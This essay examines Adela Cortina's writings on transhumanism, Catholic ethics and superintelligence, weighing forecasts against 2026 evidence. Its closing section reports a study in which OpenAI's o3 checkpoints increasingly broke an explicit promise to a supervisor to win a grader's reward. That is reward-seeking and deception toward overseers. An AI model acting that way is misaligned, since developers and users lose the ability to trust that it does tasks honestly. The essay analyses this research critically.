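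These authors can accept Cendra's point that technology cannot save anyone, because technology may still contribute to salvation without producing it alone. Melloni accepts this when he says, in the text Cortina quotes, that technology can be an instrument in the passage from matter to spirit. The religious objection therefore rules out technology as a substitute for God but leaves open which enhancements a Christian may accept.

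### Advanced humanism

Cortina's advanced humanism adds ethical limits and an openness to the spiritual to the idea that technology should serve people. In the Santander paper, he asks for a global "ethics of improvement" that would help people tell apart four kinds of technology:

- technologies that support the development of the whole person and improve humanity as a whole
- technologies that legitimately reduce or overcome a disability caused by illness or accident
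- technologies that aim to increase a healthy individual's physical or mental performance exponentially
- technologies whose effects people clearly sense to be undesirable for the individual or for humanity.

Cortina approves of the first two and rejects the last, but he doesn't say whether healthy people may use technology to perform better. He says only that probably not everything we can do would be good for us, and recommends humility and prudence. The categories also overlap, because some depend on a technology's purpose and others on its effects. For example, a drug that sharpens a healthy surgeon's concentration raises individual performance, but if it saves patients, it arguably improves humanity too.

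Natural law is supposed to help with such cases. Cortina holds a "dynamic" version of it, in which the human project stays open to biological, cultural, technological and spiritual evolution. He can therefore welcome change, but he cannot reject an enhancement just because it changes human nature. An essay in the National Catholic Reporter, drawing on the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, argues that the metaphysics of Leo XIV's encyclical is no longer adequate to an evolving world. Cortina himself likes to quote Teilhard's belief that evolution moves towards the Spirit. Because he wants firm limits as well as an evolving human nature, he needs some further principle to determine where those limits are.

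Cortina also wants the public to debate these questions democratically, but he believes some limits must never be crossed, whatever the majority thinks. The two positions are compatible, since any constitution with a list of rights combines them. In January 2016, he and Serra based the limits on the dignity of persons and the principles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. But people in this debate disagree about dignity itself, and Bostrom appeals to it too. Cortina acknowledged in 2018 that nobody had yet established the limits, and he called for a new universal declaration of human values.

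### A brain implant as a test

Suppose a paralysed woman has an implant that reads signals from her brain and lets her type by thinking. The implant is clearly acceptable under Cortina's scheme, because it overcomes a disability. If a healthy man wants the same implant to work faster, it becomes a technology for individual performance, and the scheme doesn't settle whether that is acceptable. Now suppose a software update would let the woman type faster than any healthy person. The update would turn her treatment into an enhancement without further surgery, and her doctors could not use the scheme to decide whether to install it.

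Torcal's criterion is that people should develop technology they can integrate into every dimension of their lives. This is more useful than it sounds, because researchers could ask people with implants how the device has affected their moods, relationships and sense of being themselves. But they would first have to let some people have the implant.

Cortina came closest to discussing this case in the 2018 interview, when he said that a pacemaker "is nothing", but that a smart pacemaker or an implantable chip is another matter. This doesn't fit his 2015 scheme, because a smart pacemaker treats the same failing heart as an ordinary one. The difference is presumably that a smart pacemaker can collect data and communicate with machines outside the body. If so, his worry about implants is about control and has little to do with the line between treatment and enhancement.

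That worry suggests a more practical test, in which a regulator would ask who can read the implant's signals, who can change its software, and whether the user can refuse it or have it removed without losing a job. Similarly, under the principles in Exaudi's commentary on the encyclical, companies that hold power over everyday life must be transparent and accountable, and patents, algorithms and data are among the goods meant for everyone.

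A soldier's implant would probably fail this test, because soldiers cannot easily refuse orders. The paralysed woman's would pass if she controlled the data, and so would the healthy man's. Cortina might not like this last result, but to forbid the healthy man's implant he would need to show that it violates human nature even when the user consents and nobody else is harmed, and he would then face Diéguez's objection again.

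### From integration to "technological messianism"

Cortina's early statements are largely questions. In March 2015, Valors introduced his book with Serra by asking whether everything technologically possible is good for people, and which parts of the human condition we are unwilling to give up. In the Santander paper a few months later, he hoped for a "wise integration" of new technology with the conservation of human and natural life. He thought this could produce a qualitative leap in evolution, provided both sides respected human freedom and the dignity of nature. He also worried that if technology developed without ethics, large parts of society might reject every artificial improvement, and some people might live as "humanish", much as the Amish live apart from industrial progress.

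By 2018 Cortina was describing transhumanism as a particularly dangerous ideology. He told Hogar de la Madre that ideologies arrive gently, appearing to offer something good such as better health, and end up totalitarian and compulsory for everyone. He traced transhumanism to the Enlightenment, Nietzsche and eugenics, and called "gender ideology" a door to it. He compared workplace microchips to the mark of the beast in the Book of Revelation, but insisted in the same interview that technology is not bad and has many benefits.

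Cortina uses his strongest language in the essay *Prophetic Knowledge*, where he calls radical transhumanism a "technological messianism" and asks whether the Antichrist will use superintelligence to dominate humanity. Exaudi posted the essay in September 2025, but it first appeared in November 2019, so it doesn't show that he became more alarmed as AI improved in the 2020s. Much of the essay comes from the Mexican theologian Alberto Villasana, including a story that the Freemason Albert Pike planned three world wars in a letter of 1871. There is no good evidence that Pike wrote such a letter. Cortina attributes the story to Villasana and others but doesn't caution readers about it, which is a reason to check his political claims elsewhere.

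In 2015 and 2018, Cortina wanted a "global ethics" to guide technology. In the same 2019 essay, he repeated the writer Marguerite Peeters's view that it hides an anti-Christian agenda, and contrasted global ethics with a universal ethics based on natural law. This less obvious change matters more for his proposals than the talk of the Antichrist, because it narrows the group of people who could agree on the limits he wants.

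His audiences may explain some of the difference in tone. He was talking to a religious magazine in 2018 and to bishops in 2024, when he spoke of a "bioideology" and a "new messianism". But he republished the 2019 essays in 2025, so he had evidently not changed his mind about them.

Cortina was still writing long essays on the subject in 2026, including "Transforming Ourselves Without Losing Ourselves", which Exaudi published on 19 October, but he sounded calmer. In May, Pope Leo XIV wrote in the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) that people should not regard technology in itself as hostile to humanity. Cortina discussed the encyclical on the Catalan station Ràdio Estel, in comments reported in Exaudi's *Was it building a digital Tower of Babel?* He said that the Church's view was not technophobic, and compared AI to a car, which is extremely useful but leads to disaster at 200 kilometres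 an hour. He added that AI can help people but will never replace them.

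## Superhuman AI: Cortina's doubts, the forecasts and the evidence

Cortina raises three questions that evidence can help to answer: whether superhuman AI is coming, whether machines can think, and whether their goals could diverge from ours. He says much less about them than about ethics, so most of the detailed arguments come from other writers.

### Critics who dispute the forecast

According to Exaudi's summary of his June 2024 address, Cortina placed the singularity "in the coming years". Several Spanish philosophers have asked whether it will happen at all.

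*La singularidad tecnológica y el desafio posthumano* (Diéguez, 2016) challenges the trend behind Kurzweil's dates. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every eighteen months to two years. Diéguez points out that no physical mechanism sustains this doubling, and that every known case of exponential growth levels off sooner or later. Kurzweil expects new technologies to keep replacing old ones, but Diéguez replies that this series must end too, and that Kurzweil simply assumes it will last until machines are powerful enough to transform the world.

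Diéguez's other objection is that more calculating power is not the same as more intelligence, which would hold even if chips improved for ever. The AI of 2016 could beat people at Go or at a television quiz, but each system was useless outside its own field. He also cites a 2006 article in *AI Magazine* in which 25 leading researchers discussed the next 25 years of their subject, and none mentioned superintelligence. He concedes that nobody has proved superintelligence impossible, but thinks it might be too hard for people ever to build.

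Adela Cortina objects that the forecast is unscientific because it breaks Kant's rule that a scientific claim must stay within possible experience. She applies the rule even to the prediction of an AI as versatile as a person, and suspects that the promoters of superintelligence want funding, prestige and power. The rule is reasonable, but a forecast that names a date and describes what a machine will do satisfies it, because people can check whether the forecast comes true. The rule works better against Kurzweil's grander claim that intelligence will spread through the universe.

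Broncano (2025), in *Las entrañas de la inteligencia artificial y lo entrañable de su uso*, also rejects the singularity. He argues that machines would first need a generality like ours, which he divides into four grades:

1. Recombining concepts. Someone who can think that John is happy and that Harry is sad can also think that John is sad.
2. Connecting concepts with physical skills and emotions, including when guessing the best explanation of something.
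3. Judging one's own chances of success before starting a task, and having one's own order of values.
4. Turning bodily experience into a life story in which other people take part.

Broncano says a machine at the second grade might solve problems no human can, but that this would still not be the singularity. On that definition, no list of solved problems could prove him wrong. Good and Kurzweil, however, never claimed that a superintelligent machine would need a life story. Broncano's view is easier to test when he says he would be astonished by an AI that uses several senses, moves through open physical and social surroundings without a map, and solves completely new problems there.

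### The Avatar project's deadlines

Some forecasts have already come due. In the Santander paper, Cortina describes the stages of Avatar 2045, the plan of the Russian businessman Dmitry Itskov to make people "cybernetically" immortal:

| Planned dates | What the project would achieve | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2020 | Affordable android "avatars" in general use, which people control through a brain–computer interface | Missed |
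| 2020–2025 | A life-support system for a human brain outside its body, linked to a robot | Missed |
| 2030–2035 | A computer model of the brain and consciousness, and then the transfer of a person's consciousness to an artificial body | Not yet due |
| 2045 | New bodies for these minds, far more capable than ours and perhaps holographic | Not yet due |

The first stage had some basis in research. By 2012 paralysed volunteers had moved robotic arms through brain implants, but in 2020 such implants were still experimental and nobody was selling affordable androids. Researchers have not come close to the second stage, keeping a person alive in a robot. In 2019 scientists at Yale restored some cellular activity in the brains of pigs that had been dead for four hours, but saw no sign of consciousness.

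Cortina says the project is "perhaps" science fiction, but that transhumanists take it seriously and include such aims in their funding programmes. The missed deadlines are evidence against his source's timetable for mind uploading and a reason for more caution about Kurzweil's forecast of brain robots in the 2030s. They have little bearing on whether a machine will surpass us, because Itskov's first two stages depend much more on surgery and biology than on AI.

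### Kurzweil's dates in late 2026

Machine intelligence has done far better than the Avatar project. In November 2026 a proof, made with AI, appeared for the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In the same month Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026) described in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen". The result concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. As the table grows, the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent increases faster than any fixed power of the table's size. The question had been open since the late 1970s. Both companies also supplied versions that the computer program Lean can check step by step.

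These results undermine much of what Diéguez wrote in 2016. The same chatbot can now write software, translate a letter and work on a mathematical problem, so AI is no longer useless outside a single field. The 2006 article also looks like a poor guide to the 25 years it covered, which end in 2031. But mathematics suits machines unusually well, because a program can check whether a proof is correct. Superintelligence would require similar success in fields such as politics or medicine, where nobody can check an answer so quickly. The proofs also meet only half of Broncano's test, because the problems were new but solving them didn't involve finding one's way through an unfamiliar city.

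Good and Kurzweil both expected AI to speed up its own development. The best evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had a small team examine Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and interview about fifteen employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

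If the pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, so Anthropic's models are improving about two-thirds faster than they otherwise would. METR is also confident that faster growth in computing power for training doesn't explain the acceleration. This weakens Diéguez's argument from Moore's law, because progress in AI can evidently speed up for reasons other than hardware.

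The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR says the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is right because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

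A single doubling of the pace could be the early stage of Good's intelligence explosion, or a large one-off boost from AI, after which further improvements become harder to find. To tell which, METR would have to repeat the measurement and see whether better models keep raising the pace. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

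Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI, which seemed extreme in 2005, is now close to what leading developers expect. The Free Press Journal reported in "'It's Soon'" (October 2026) that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. His co-founder Shane Legg gives a provisional 65 per cent chance of "Minimal AGI", a less demanding standard, before 2028, according to Digg's "Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot" (November 2026).

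Both men have a professional interest in AI, and in February 2026 Diéguez, in *El apocalipsis*, warned against taking such people at their word. He thinks they speak with too much certainty about what nobody knows, and that talk of superintelligence is partly marketing. When he asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether Silicon Valley's leaders were sincere about the dangers, it answered that many may be truly frightened, but that the same talk also attracts capital. Diéguez agreed. This is a good reason to discount the exact percentages, but not the proofs, which anyone with the right software can check.

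Two tests would do more to settle the matter than another forecast. Hassabis has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 in 2002 that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, judges converse by text and try to tell the computer from humans. Under the bet's rules, each judge interviews each candidate for two hours.

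On present evidence, Kurzweil could well be right about 2029. The proofs and METR's figures support the arrival of superhuman machines, but they give much less support to his date of 2045, because his singularity is a merger with machines that would make people superhuman too. The robots that he expects to connect our brains to the cloud don't exist.

### Do machines think?

In the Santander paper, Cortina gives the philosopher Jordi Pigem's answer: "Machines do not think, they only calculate." Pigem argues that calculating intelligence understands only lifeless things, and that true intelligence is natural and "cordial", or of the heart. He prefers to see the universe as basically alive. He cites the physicists Erwin Schrödinger and Eugene Wigner for the view that consciousness, not matter, is the basis of reality, and says that understanding this takes true intelligence rather than mere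 calculation.

Pigem doesn't separate two possible meanings of "They only calculate": that calculation can never produce an original discovery, and that a machine has no inner experience while it works. The proofs of 2026 show that the first is false, since mathematicians had failed to prove VP ≠ VNP for more than forty years. The proofs are irrelevant to the second, because a system could find them with or without experiencing anything. So a reader can easily mistake Pigem's doubts about experience for a claim about what machines can't do.

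Jurado González (2023), in *Por una aproximación humanista no reaccionaria a la IA*, warns his fellow humanists against several arguments of this kind. Some people look for the essence of intelligence in the Latin origin of the word. Others treat emotion or learning by imitation as uniquely human, although many animals have both. Others stop calling a task intelligent as soon as a machine can do it, which is known as the "AI effect". This makes their position impossible to refute, but it also means that the word "intelligence" can no longer be used to predict what machines will be able to do.

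Jurado González also questions the reply that a machine "only simulates" understanding. He accepts that manipulating symbols may not be enough for meaning, as the philosopher John Searle argued, but asks why a machine could never connect symbols with the world as our brains do. He recommends "Turing's courtesy", which means asking a machine for no more proof that it thinks than we ask of our friends, who rarely have to give any.

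A better objection is Adela Cortina's view that a machine cannot have general intelligence without a body, because common sense comes from bodily experience. The AI researcher Yann LeCun estimates that by the age of four, a child has taken in about 10<sup>15</sup> bytes through the eyes alone, roughly a hundred times as much as all the text used to train a large language model. His estimate, which Jurado González repeats, gives Cortina's view some support. But systems without bodies have now proved theorems that human mathematicians could not, so a body is clearly not necessary for every kind of advanced thought. It may still be necessary for the common sense needed to look after a toddler.

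The futurist Jordi Serra del Pino argues almost the opposite of what Pigem does. He suggests that computer viruses may already be a primitive form of artificial life. In the passages that Cortina quotes, he argues that evolution favours whatever is best at handling complexity, processing information and organising itself. He thinks machines already store and transmit information better than we do, and that we could no longer function without them. They also tolerate cold and changes in the biosphere better. He concludes that if sentient artificial life appears, it will be the new dominant species.

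His evidence doesn't fully support his conclusion. People depend on computers, but this doesn't show that computers organise themselves, since people still build the power stations and replace the broken parts. He also relies on a chatbot that "passed" the Turing test in 2014, but it did so by persuading a third of the judges, in five-minute conversations, that it was a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy. The results of 2026 are much better evidence for his claim about ability, but they don't show that machines can reproduce and maintain themselves without us, which a dominant species would have to do.

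Cortina writes only that perhaps no non-biological computer will ever be conscious, and adds "who knows?" His position is reasonable and still the safest one. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that even a complete account of what a brain does would leave open why any experience accompanies it, which he calls the "hard problem." Daniel Dennett and many neuroscientists deny that this is a separate problem. A chatbot's statements about its feelings cannot settle whether it is conscious, because it learned to talk about feelings from human writing. Scientists would first need a theory of consciousness confirmed in people and animals, and the leading theories disagree about whether computers could be conscious.

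Ability is far easier to test, but Jurado González thought it as rash to say that AI would certainly surpass us as to say that it never would. He expected people and AI to collaborate more closely in the near future, with AI as an assistant or "copilot". That was a sensible expectation in early 2024, but AI has already gone beyond the role of assistant in parts of mathematics.

### Could a machine's goals diverge from ours?

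Right after his remark about consciousness, Cortina asks what would happen if an AI's goals came to differ from ours, "as happens in science fiction plots". He then mentions a January 2015 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology. The signatories included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bostrom.

The letter's signatories called for more research to make AI "robust and beneficial", so that increasingly capable systems would do what people want. In an accompanying document, Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark listed topics for this research, from the effects of AI on employment to ways of keeping control of a system after it starts running. The signatories didn't ask anyone to restrict AI research, although Diéguez describes the letter as a call for stricter control of it.

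Cortina's summary is fairer. He reports that the signatories set out AI's benefits and wanted people to assess its future effects and safety, though the emphasis on "global connectivity" seems to be his own. He then moves straight on to superlongevity. He doesn't explain how a machine could acquire the wrong goals, and the four kinds of technology in his "ethics of improvement" all concern changes to human beings, so his ethics offers little to an engineer who wants to know whether an AI will follow instructions.

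Cortina also makes the question seem more remote than it is by raising it next to consciousness and science fiction. A machine doesn't need to be conscious, or to hate anyone, to pursue a harmful goal. Diéguez makes this point with Bostrom's example of a machine that makes as many paper clips as possible and would destroy us through indifference. Adela Cortina adds that machines able to learn for themselves might not keep the values people gave them.

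Researchers can now study a milder form of the problem in real systems. Developers often train a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developers want the model to do the task properly, but it may instead learn to produce whatever the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this "reward-seeking" in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that aims to do the task properly, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish them.

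Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way round this. They further trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. In the second copy's documents, the grader rewards honesty and the leaders prefer finishing the task. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The first copy would break the promise less often than the second if the model followed the company's leaders, and more often if it followed the grader.

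The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version followed the grader far more closely and often acknowledged this choice in its written reasoning. In a wider set of 14 coding tests, later versions also sided with the grader more, although the strength of the trend varied. When the documents described a conflict that didn't involve the grader, such as one between users and company leaders, the model's preferences changed comparatively little. Training had therefore made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular.

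This is good evidence that ordinary training can give a machine goals its developers didn't intend. It doesn't show that the models people use today would behave the same way, because companies add safety training before releasing them. It also doesn't show that o3 wanted power or would harm anyone. To settle how dangerous the problem is, researchers would need similar measurements on finished models, in situations where following the grader could do serious damage.

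Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase because companies are greatly expanding this kind of training. It may also be hard to remove. A model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards gets the same score as an honest one, so training doesn't penalise it.
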